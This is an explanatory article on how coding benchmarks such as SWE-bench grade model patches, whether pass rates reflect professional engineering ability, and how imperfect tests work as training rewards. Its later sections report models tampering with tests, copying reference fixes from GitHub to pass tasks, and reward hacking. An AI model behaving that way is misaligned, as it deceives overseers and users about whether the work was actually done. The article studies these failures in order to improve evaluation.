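# Coding benchmark pass rates, professional software engineering ability, and the training of coding models

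## How a coding benchmark scores a patch, and how professional work is judged

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with an automatic method of grading the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare language models that write and edit code. The result is usually a pass rate, the percentage of tasks on which the model's submission meets the acceptance criteria. In most benchmarks, this means that the code passes a set of automated tests. Companies report pass rates when they announce new models, researchers use them to compare methods, and developers train new models on similar tasks. People disagree about how well a pass rate indicates a model's ability to do a professional software engineer's work, and much of that disagreement stems from how the grading works.

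### One task from issue to verdict

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in 2023, and it set the pattern for many later benchmarks. It draws on GitHub, a website where programmers keep codebases (repositories) and discuss changes to them. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short written report. Somebody then writes a patch, a set of changes to the codebase, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, the developers who can accept changes, review the pull request and then merge it, send it back or reject it. Once they have merged a patch, the repository's history holds the issue, the code before the patch, the patch itself and often new tests.

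OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a small example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` made the function crash because it used a variable before giving it a value. The issue consists of a title and a few lines of code that reproduce the crash. The pull request that fixed the bug also added a line to the project's tests to check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

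SWE-bench turns such a history into a task by splitting the pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch. The rest becomes the reference patch, the human-written solution, often called the gold patch. SWE-bench then runs the tests without the reference patch and again with it. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it detects the reported problem. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, and it guards against a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another.

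Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 93,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. After trial runs, they removed those that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that only the reference patch introduces, since a model would have to guess the function's name. That left 2,294 tasks.

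The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. It does not see the reference patch or the tests that will score its work, which are called hidden tests. It works inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and context and runs it in a loop. In 2023 the harness hardly existed. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Today's agents open files, run commands and revise their work before submitting it. On the SymPy task, an agent would probably run the code from the issue, see the crash, trace the variable and edit the function.

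Then the grading software takes over. Jimenez and colleagues lay down these steps:

1. Restore the repository to the saved state from which the original pull request started.
2. Load the right version of Python and the libraries that the project needs, and install the project.
3. Apply the test patch, so that the new tests are in place.
4. Apply the model's patch. If it does not fit, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
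5. Run the test files that the original pull request changed, and record the result of each test.
6. Compare the results with the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the record counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. If *r* is 1 for a resolved task and 0 for any other, the pass rate over *N* tasks is

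(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

The scoring gives no partial credit. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a typical task uses a single test to check whether the bug is gone. A patch that removes the bug but fails one of the 51 pass-to-pass tests scores zero, the same as an empty patch. Because step 5 covers only the test files that the original pull request changed, damage elsewhere in the repository does not affect the score.

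A grader can accept a wrong or incomplete solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). In the SymPy task, a patch that returned the right answer only for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` would pass the new test, but the function would still crash on similar inputs. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a common type of false negative, in which the model's code works but its functions have different names from the ones that the hidden tests call.

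The same tests serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model makes many complete attempts (rollouts) at a task, and training makes the behaviour that led to a pass more likely. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models trained on SWE-bench-style tasks learn strategies for exploring a codebase and planning a change, as well as for writing code.

A pass rate, strictly speaking, belongs to a model and a harness together. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, collected scores for the same model in different harnesses. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3 to 70.2 percent with a custom harness, and GPT-4o from 23 to 33.2 percent when one public harness replaced another. The tools behind such differences can be quite humble. SWE-agent, a harness that many researchers have used, has a file viewer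 that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. (The word has a second use. In the documentation of SWE-bench, the harness is the grading software that applies patches and runs tests.)

### From short functions to whole repositories

The early benchmarks for code-writing models set short, self-contained exercises. HumanEval (2021) has 164 handwritten problems, MBPP has about 1,000 beginner-level Python problems, and APPS has 10,000 problems that range from simple to hard. SWE-bench (2023) introduced tasks set in whole repositories, and the best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of them. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of those tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. It then worked with the creators of SWE-bench to release the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent. By June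 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5 percent, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own reports. OpenAI had by then abandoned the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro in 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Its reference patches average 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. The best model in the first published results resolved 43.6 percent of the public tasks, and nine months later Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent.

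By autumn 2026 the selection had widened again. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks across the developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two appear in all three reports.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Reports that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 long tasks, written from scratch, in 91 open-source repositories | Handwritten tests of the software's behaviour | All three |
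| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks at a computer's command line | Automated tests | All three |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 150 tasks by the maintainers of 36 repositories | Tests, other automatic checks and a language model with a rubric | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE 2 | 34 tasks, among them scientific computing and AI research | Automated checks | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SWE-Atlas, question-answering part | 124 questions about codebases | A language model with a rubric | GPT-6 Astra |
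| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 tasks in nine programming languages | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks with images or video, from 17 JavaScript libraries | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 descriptions of web applications to build | An AI agent that tries out each application in a browser | Gemini 4 Argon |

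Whatever returns the verdict on a patch is called a verifier, and the table has several kinds. FrontierCode's rubric covers the quality of the tests that the model writes, whether the patch stays within its task, and whether it follows the conventions of the codebase. Failing any criterion that the maintainers marked as blocking sets the rubric score to zero. Berndt and colleagues had enough information to classify the metrics of eight of the nine benchmarks, and seven of those eight still report a pass rate.

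### What a professional engineer answers for

In the SymPy task, somebody had noticed the problem, reduced it to a few lines and reported it as a bug before the model started work. Engineers often have to start well before that point. Another case from OpenAI's 2024 article concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one of its functions accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The issue doesn't establish whether the behaviour was a mistake. An engineer could make the setting work, delete it or leave it alone. The discussion on the pull request led to a decision to keep the setting temporarily, with a warning, and remove it two versions later so that people had time to adjust their programs. This change takes only a few lines of code, and most of the work was deciding to make it.

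Deng and colleagues observe that reproducing and solving an issue typically takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers, often with screenshots and links. To make the tasks in SWE-bench Pro fair, they therefore had people write out the requirements for each one. Their main experiments test whether a model can build what a detailed description calls for, with little need to work out what somebody wants.

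Design is another part of the job. When Jimenez and colleagues read a small sample of patches in 2023, they found that the human ones often improved the structure of the code and prevented future problems, while the models' patches solved the reported problem with little regard for the codebase's style. Those models are long obsolete, but the conclusion that passing tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code does not depend on the model. A hidden test gives the same result for a clumsy solution and an elegant one as long as both behave the same way when it runs.

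Engineers also review their colleagues' patches and write tests to catch future mistakes, whereas SWE-bench takes its tests from the original pull request. Their code has to run in production with real users and data, and other people have to be able to read and change it years later. Senior engineers are also responsible for decisions that may involve little code. The *DAYJOB* page from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describes a benchmark of such decisions: choosing an architecture, spotting hidden risks, and recognising when technically correct code should not be released to users.

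No single number covers all of this, so researchers use proxies they can count. One is whether a patch is mergeable, meaning good enough for a maintainer to accept into the main codebase without further changes. That judgement includes readability and fit with the project, which tests mostly leave out. However, maintainers may disagree about the same patch, and they may overlook bugs.

Time saved is closer to what an employer pays for. Researchers measure it by comparing how long engineers take on similar work with and without the model, including time spent checking and correcting its output. The result depends on the engineers and the tasks as well as the model. A third proxy is whether anyone later reverts, or undoes, the merged change. This captures some of what happens in production, but the evidence takes months to arrive, and code can also survive because no one uses it.

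Research on human programmers has had to make similar compromises. Berndt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dieste and colleagues that measured programmers' productivity as the percentage of acceptance-test checks their code passed after two hours. They say that this measure, like pass rates, records working functions relative to one set of tests and one time limit, and that reading it as general productivity takes further evidence.

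### Construct validity: level, ranking and trend

"Software engineering ability" is a construct, a quality that people can't observe directly and have to infer from indicators. By contrast, people can count the lines in a patch directly, and they will rarely disagree about the number or what it means. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality its makers say it measures.

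Berndt and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that help show whether a measure is valid. Face validity is whether the measure looks plausible, and SWE-bench does well on this because its issues and repositories are real. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the different parts of the job. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from measures of something else, such as how well a model remembers public code. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts the outcomes it should, such as how many of a model's patches maintainers will merge.

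A score can be good for one kind of prediction and useless for another. Suppose a company releases three models, A, B and C, four months apart, with pass rates of 50, 65 and 80 percent, and maintainers review each model's patches and count the mergeable ones. The figures below are invented, and the last three columns show three ways the review might turn out.

| Model | Pass rate | Mergeable, case 1 | Mergeable, case 2 | Mergeable, case 3 |
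|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 65% | 45% | 33% | 38% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 36% | 36% |

In case 1 the pass rate is off by 20 points each time, but it ranks the models correctly and shows the right trend, because both measures rise by 15 points per release. In case 2 only the ranking is right, since real quality rises by 3 points per release while the pass rate rises by 15. In case 3 the ranking is wrong too, since model B is better but C has the higher pass rate. A manager who wants to know how much of a model's output will need rework needs the level to be right, a customer choosing between models needs only the ranking, and a forecaster extrapolating from past scores needs the trend.

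Real scores raise the same difficulties even before anyone compares them with real work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists results for three rival models on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62.7. On DeepSWE, Luna scored 67 percent and the other two scored 54 each. The spread on SWE-bench Pro could be due to chance, because with 731 public tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 64 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Luna's 13-point lead on DeepSWE is harder to attribute to chance, although with only 113 tasks, each score there has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points. A customer would therefore see a three-way tie on one benchmark and a likely winner on the other, and at most one of those results can be right about any single ability.

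Two testers can get opposite rankings from one benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model scored 74.1 percent on DeepSWE and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 72.7 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found the reverse order, with Astra at 68 percent and Sol at 72. OpenAI reported each model's best result at any effort setting, and differences in harness or chance may explain the rest of the disagreement. The two testers agree on Terminal-Bench, where Astra leads by about 20 points.

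Trends are also hard to interpret because a pass rate cannot go above 100 percent. In R&D World's table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, while the newer Mythos 5 scored 95.5 and 80.3 percent. Mythos 5 gained more percentage points on SWE-bench Pro (11.1 against 6.9), but it eliminated a larger share of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified (about 61 percent against 36).

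## Three views of what a pass rate is worth

People who accept the same benchmark scores can still disagree about what they are worth. Some treat a pass rate as a rough gauge of coding ability and a workable reward for training. Others think it overstates ability, because professionals count a patch as finished only when a reviewer accepts it. A more radical view is that a pass rate measures something else, such as skill at one narrow type of task, the quality of the harness, or how much of the benchmark the model saw in training. Few researchers hold just one of these views, and several advocates work for companies that stand to gain from the argument.

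### A rough but usable gauge

The main practical argument for pass rates is that automated tests can judge every solution by the same rule without a human reviewer. Comparing ten models on 500 tasks takes 5,000 verdicts. A panel of engineers would cost far more, and its members would sometimes disagree. Benchmark makers have also worked hard to make the rule fair. When Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro at Scale AI, they ran the tests on each reference patch several times and dropped tasks whose results varied. Human reviewers then removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task description. The aim was to give researchers and practitioners a common yardstick.

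The argument also depends on better models passing more tests. A model that understands a codebase is more likely to fix a bug in it than one that doesn't, so a large difference between two scores probably reflects some real difference in skill, even if both scores are wrong as absolute levels. Results on other kinds of work give this some support. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, reports that over about eight months Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models went from roughly 17 to 49 percent at answering questions about codebases, and from under 20 to about 45 percent at refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Meanwhile, the top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose into the high 50s. If fixing issues were unrelated to these other skills, there would be little reason for them to improve together. This is weak evidence, though, since newer models tend to be better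 at most things.

A benchmark can also remain useful for weaker models after the best ones approach a perfect score. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, made this point on the programmers' forum Hacker News in April 2026, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 93.9 percent. He agreed that the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the leading models had almost no room left to improve, while lower-scoring models could still improve. In his view, every benchmark eventually becomes saturated, and the remedy is to build new ones.

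Finally, some failures are the tests' fault. If false negatives affect all models about equally, they lower every score and leave the order alone.

### The standard is a reviewer's approval

A software company wants changes that it can merge and then maintain for years. The reviewer who decides whether to merge a patch looks at more than its behaviour, so some patches that pass the tests will go back to their authors. The share of acceptable patches is

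P(accepted) = P(pass) × P(accepted | pass) + P(fail) × P(accepted | fail)

where P(accepted | pass) is the share of passing patches that a reviewer would accept. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of its tasks, and reviewers would accept half of the passing patches and 5 percent of the failing ones. The share of acceptable patches is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, so the pass rate is 28 points too high. It would be too low only if reviewers accepted more failing patches than they turned away passing ones.

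METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass SWE-bench. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches from models of mid-2024 to late 2025. METR objects to reading a score of 60 percent as if the model could resolve 60 percent of real issues, but it does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting would probably fix many of the faults.

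Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) put the case more strongly in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They argue that models have already shown they can write correct code. As AI comes to write most production code, they say, correctness is "table stakes", and what matters is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Their employer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how customers judge such products. Their benchmark, FrontierCode, still uses tests but adds checks on scope, style and code quality.

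METR expects, however, that open-source projects may change their standards for approving code as agents write and review more of it. A project that leaves most of its maintenance to agents might care less about how easily people can read its code.

### A measure of something else

A manager can discount a pass rate that is simply too high, but that doesn't help if the score reflects a different quality from the one they care about.

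One possibility is that the tasks are too narrow. Berndt and colleagues looked in eight benchmarks' original publications for a statement of what the score is supposed to measure. They found statements for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, but had to infer what the other six were meant to measure from descriptions of the tasks. Without such a statement, readers can't judge whether the tasks leave out parts of the ability, a fault that measurement specialists call construct underrepresentation. A benchmark that asks for patches and tests them gives evidence about writing code to a description, but a model could be good at this and poor at reviewing code or working out what a customer needs. Berndt and colleagues recommend reading each score as a measure of the particular skills its tasks exercise. They add that they have identified threats to validity but have not shown that any benchmark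 is invalid. Epoch AI describes the skill that SWE-bench Verified measures as making simple edits to a codebase, since experienced engineers could finish around 90 percent of the fixes in under an hour.

Another possibility is that much of the score comes from the harness, the software around the model. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent in one harness and 79.8 percent in another. The paper compares gaps of this size to the difference between model generations. All six authors work for Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents and benefits if customers pay attention to the harness, but the leaderboard figures do not depend on that interest.

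Gorinova and colleagues also object to tests based on one person's solution. An agent may fix a fault by redesigning part of the interface, then fail because the tests only work with the old design. They consider such tests fair only when the task description leaves the agent no real choice of design. The written requirements in SWE-bench Pro are a step towards that condition. When Deng and colleagues removed these requirements and the names of the functions that the tests call, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, although the missing information may also have made the tasks harder. More detailed instructions make the tests fairer but also remove decisions that an engineer would normally make, and checking the tests more carefully does not remove this trade-off.

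The most serious objection to pass rates is contamination, or exposure to the answers during training. OpenAI gave it as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Some hidden tests require a detail missing from the issue, such as the name of a new setting. A model that has memorized the original change can supply the name, but an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world ability and increasingly reflected exposure during training.

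Press (2026) rejects the general form of this charge because scores on SWE-bench and on ProgramBench, a newer benchmark that also uses public data, were near zero at first. If training on public code were enough to memorise the answers, early models should have done well. This is a good reply to the view that the scores are nothing but recall, but a weaker one to OpenAI's complaint about recent gains, because later models may remember more of the same code.

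In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces the problem to the use of tests from pull requests, which developers write to check one specific change, not to recognise every valid solution. The company still wants benchmarks, preferably ones that experienced developers build for the purpose.

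### The same disagreement about training

A benchmark measures an existing model, but a reward shapes the next one, which can learn to repeat behavior that was rewarded by mistake. Despite this difference, the positions on training parallel those on measurement.

The most optimistic view holds that tests suffice if there are enough of them. Let *a* be the probability that the tests accept a wrong patch and *b* the probability that they reject a correct one. A correct patch receives an average reward of 1 − *b*, and a wrong patch receives *a*. As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, correct patches receive more on average, and training should favour them over many rollouts. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for a correct patch and 0.1 for a wrong one. More tests on each task can lower *a*, and more tasks help average out chance errors. Some developers of training data have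 accepted more errors for this reason. According to Gorinova and colleagues, SWE-rebench V2 gives up human validation for scale and offers more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) support this position with experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Models they trained with deliberately corrupted verdicts learned nearly as well, on average, as models trained with uncorrupted ones when error rates were moderate. The experiments used small models and simple Python problems, and they do not claim to have found a general limit on tolerable error. Their artificial errors did not include lasting blind spots, and the calculation above also assumes there are none. If a test suite always accepts one kind of wrong patch, *a* is 1 for that kind, and the model gets at least as much reward from the shortcut as from a real fix.

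A more cautious view is that tests need supplements. If the reward ignores readability, adding more tests gives a model no reason to write readable code. Rubrics or a second model acting as a judge can reward some of what tests leave out, and a monitor can check the steps that produced the patch for cheating. People who judge code by whether a reviewer would approve it have good reason to want these additions, because they want the model to learn what reviewers look for.

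*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, takes the most pessimistic position. It argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. Nobody can measure a user's intent directly, so training relies on proxies such as tests, rubrics and human ratings. Users often can't state everything they want until they see a result that violates some unspoken expectation, so these proxies are incomplete from the start. Training then makes the gap matter more, because it rewards the model for satisfying the proxy even where the proxy differs from the user's intent. As the model gets stronger, it may find more ways to earn the reward without doing the task (reward hacking), or it may pass nearly everything, so that the reward no longer separates better attempts from worse ones.

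The Qwen Team judge a verifier by whether it is scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier produces verdicts efficiently enough for training. A faithful one gives verdicts that reflect what the user really wants, and a robust one remains faithful on unusual inputs and when a model is learning to exploit it. The team argue that most existing methods have only two of these qualities.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
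|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer of the intent | Relatively |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are generalisations. The same team reports that models learned to tamper with tests and look up existing fixes, so "relatively" is an important qualifier. They conclude that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves. A new verifier restores a useful reward only until the model catches up.

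The Qwen Team support their argument with Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. This rules out a perfect universal checker, but a checker could still be good enough for one set of tasks and one training run. The argument also gives no estimate of how long a fixed reward will remain useful. Plesner and colleagues could therefore be right about a small model today while the Qwen Team are right about its stronger successors.

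### What the evidence would have to settle

These views are largely compatible. METR says that benchmarks carry some signal and advises forecasters to treat them as one piece of evidence. Deng and colleagues concede that correct solutions may fail their tests, and they would like to see rubrics and human judgements of maintainability. Siegel, who also works at Scale AI, regards passing tests as necessary but insufficient for a good refactor, and says that coding ability is not a single capability. He deliberately measures the model and harness together because people use them together. Gorinova and colleagues agree that these combined scores reflect real usage, and object only to attributing them to the model or relying on them alone. One can consistently hold that pass rates usually rank models correctly, that half of the passing patches would need more work, and that a different harness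 would change the numbers.

The views conflict when someone uses the score for a particular purpose. OpenAI's claim about exposure contradicts the view that recent gains on SWE-bench Verified show a trend in engineering ability. A manager can usefully discount the score for unmergeable patches only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own. In training, the hope that errors will average out is hard to reconcile with the claim that a stronger model will learn to exploit the systematic ones.

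Evidence could settle most of these disputes. The open questions are factual:

- How often do tests accept wrong patches or reject correct ones, and do the errors favour some models over others?
- What share of passing patches would maintainers merge, and does that share change as models improve?
- How closely do benchmark tasks resemble the work that engineers do?
- Do engineers who use higher-scoring models finish more work, or better work?
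- How many wrong verdicts can training absorb, and how much more harm does a permanent blind spot do than the same number of random errors?
- What habits do models acquire when passing the tests is the only goal?
- Do gains from training carry over to unfamiliar code and new kinds of task? Exposure to the answers would be a much less convincing explanation if they did.
- Can developers build rewards that capture more of a reviewer's judgement and are still cheap enough for training and hard to exploit?

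## Does passing the tests mean the problem is solved?

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 estimate how often hidden tests reject correct patches and how often they accept wrong ones. Their results vary widely, partly because they count different things as errors.

### Correct patches that fail

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue pointing out that the diagrams ignored type hints, the optional notes that give a variable's type. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests in the resulting benchmark task, pylint-4551, import it by that name. The name does not appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

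The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. Its tests check fixes for issues that the task description doesn't mention. The description covers one bug, in which a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic (where only the remainder after a division counts) sometimes leaves zero out of its list of roots. The original pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

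OpenAI calls tests like pylint's narrow, because they enforce one way of writing the solution, and tests like SymPy's wide, because they check for functions that the task description doesn't mention. In February 2026 it audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. Narrow tests affected 35.5 percent, wide tests 18.8 percent, and other problems 5.1 percent.

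The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble solving. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

METR got a much lower figure from the same benchmark. For its study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one issue (3.7 percent). Both results can be right, because the samples differ. OpenAI's selection was likely to include the broken tasks, since even a strong model will keep failing a task if its tests require a function name that nobody could guess. METR's patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, which also failed many tasks because their solutions were wrong. The patches covered three repositories, which did not include pylint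 or SymPy.

The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular failing patch was good enough to merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and also have a real bug. METR's check covered only 27 issues, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 19 percent.

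*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks similar to those in SWE-bench, without selecting them for difficulty. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, picked out lines in the tests that might reject a correct patch. For each suspect line, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the relevant detail. If the tests rejected the patch, that demonstrated the fault. The audit found such faults in 1,091 tasks (48 percent), and both models confirmed 963 of them. Because the agents wrote these patches specifically to expose bad tests, the audit shows on how many tasks a correct patch can fail, but not how often correct patches fail in practice.

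Some patches fail for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports ten runs of SWE-bench Verified on the benchmark's own reference patches. On average, 98.56 percent passed. Seven tasks failed every time, and two failed once each. On FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, the reference patches at first passed only 37 percent of the tasks. After the researchers repaired the software environment and removed one of the 156 tasks, the figure rose to 99.8 percent. A benchmark maker can catch this type of error with little effort by grading the reference patches before testing any model.

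### An 80 percent score on a broken benchmark

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after estimating from an audit that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent.

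By then the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. The model with the top score passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. The agents flagged this as the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. Those shares amount to about 30 and 69 tasks, too few to explain the result fully, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions left something out. It could have inferred the expected names from nearby code or reproduced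 the original fix from its training data.

A model that passes the tests could also have looked up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 would lower a score by almost 16 points. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking such lookups turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. They do not name the model that copied from GitHub, so these results do not show how much copying contributed to the score of 80.3 percent.

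Dan and colleagues work at Scale AI, which published the original benchmark, and at Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The total of 480 is much larger than OpenAI's, but 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control the grading, for example to stop the software from running an entire repository's tests. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions left out.

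One of those tasks asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program cannot read an application's name, it has to use the folder's name. The models reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. None of the systems the researchers tried on the old version solved this task. Once the instructions specified removing the `.app` ending, all five systems they compared solved it. The researchers checked 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, 18 of these had not been solved by any system, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

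Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent on the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the best models' failures on the old version. The repairs also removed some guesswork, so the new tasks are easier as well as fairer.

### Wrong patches that pass

SymPy has a function that creates a point from two coordinates and rejects imaginary numbers. A user found that it also rejected ordinary numbers when automatic simplification was off. An AI tool called CodeStory wrote a patch (for the task sympy-22714) that skips the check for imaginary numbers whenever simplification is off. The patch removes the error and passes the hidden tests, but the function now accepts imaginary coordinates when simplification is off. The reference patch corrects the check instead of skipping it.

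In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found this example among the passing patches of three leading tools on SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all of each project's tests, not only the test files that the benchmark uses, an average of 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed. They then used differential testing, in which a language model writes new tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other, and found that 29.6 percent of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

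Patches that behave differently are not necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and were certain that 28.6 percent were incorrect. From their combined results, they estimate that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong and that this raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

Later studies found more errors with stronger tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, and others designed to catch plausible mistakes. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of the passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the system that held it dropped to fifth place. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 26.8 percent for the same benchmark, but it counts any patch that a new test can distinguish from the reference patch.

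New tests can repeat the mistake in the pylint task. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Yu and colleagues checked their added tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests before the main experiment. If they missed any, some of the patches they rejected may have been correct.

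In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by deriving their tests from the task description. A language model looks for a requirement that a passing patch may violate and writes a test for that requirement. The reference patch has to pass the test. A second model then reads the description, without relying on the reference patch, and throws out any test for something the description does not require. The patch counts as wrong only if it fails a test that remains after both checks.

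| Benchmark | Attempts | Passes | Passes found wrong | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |

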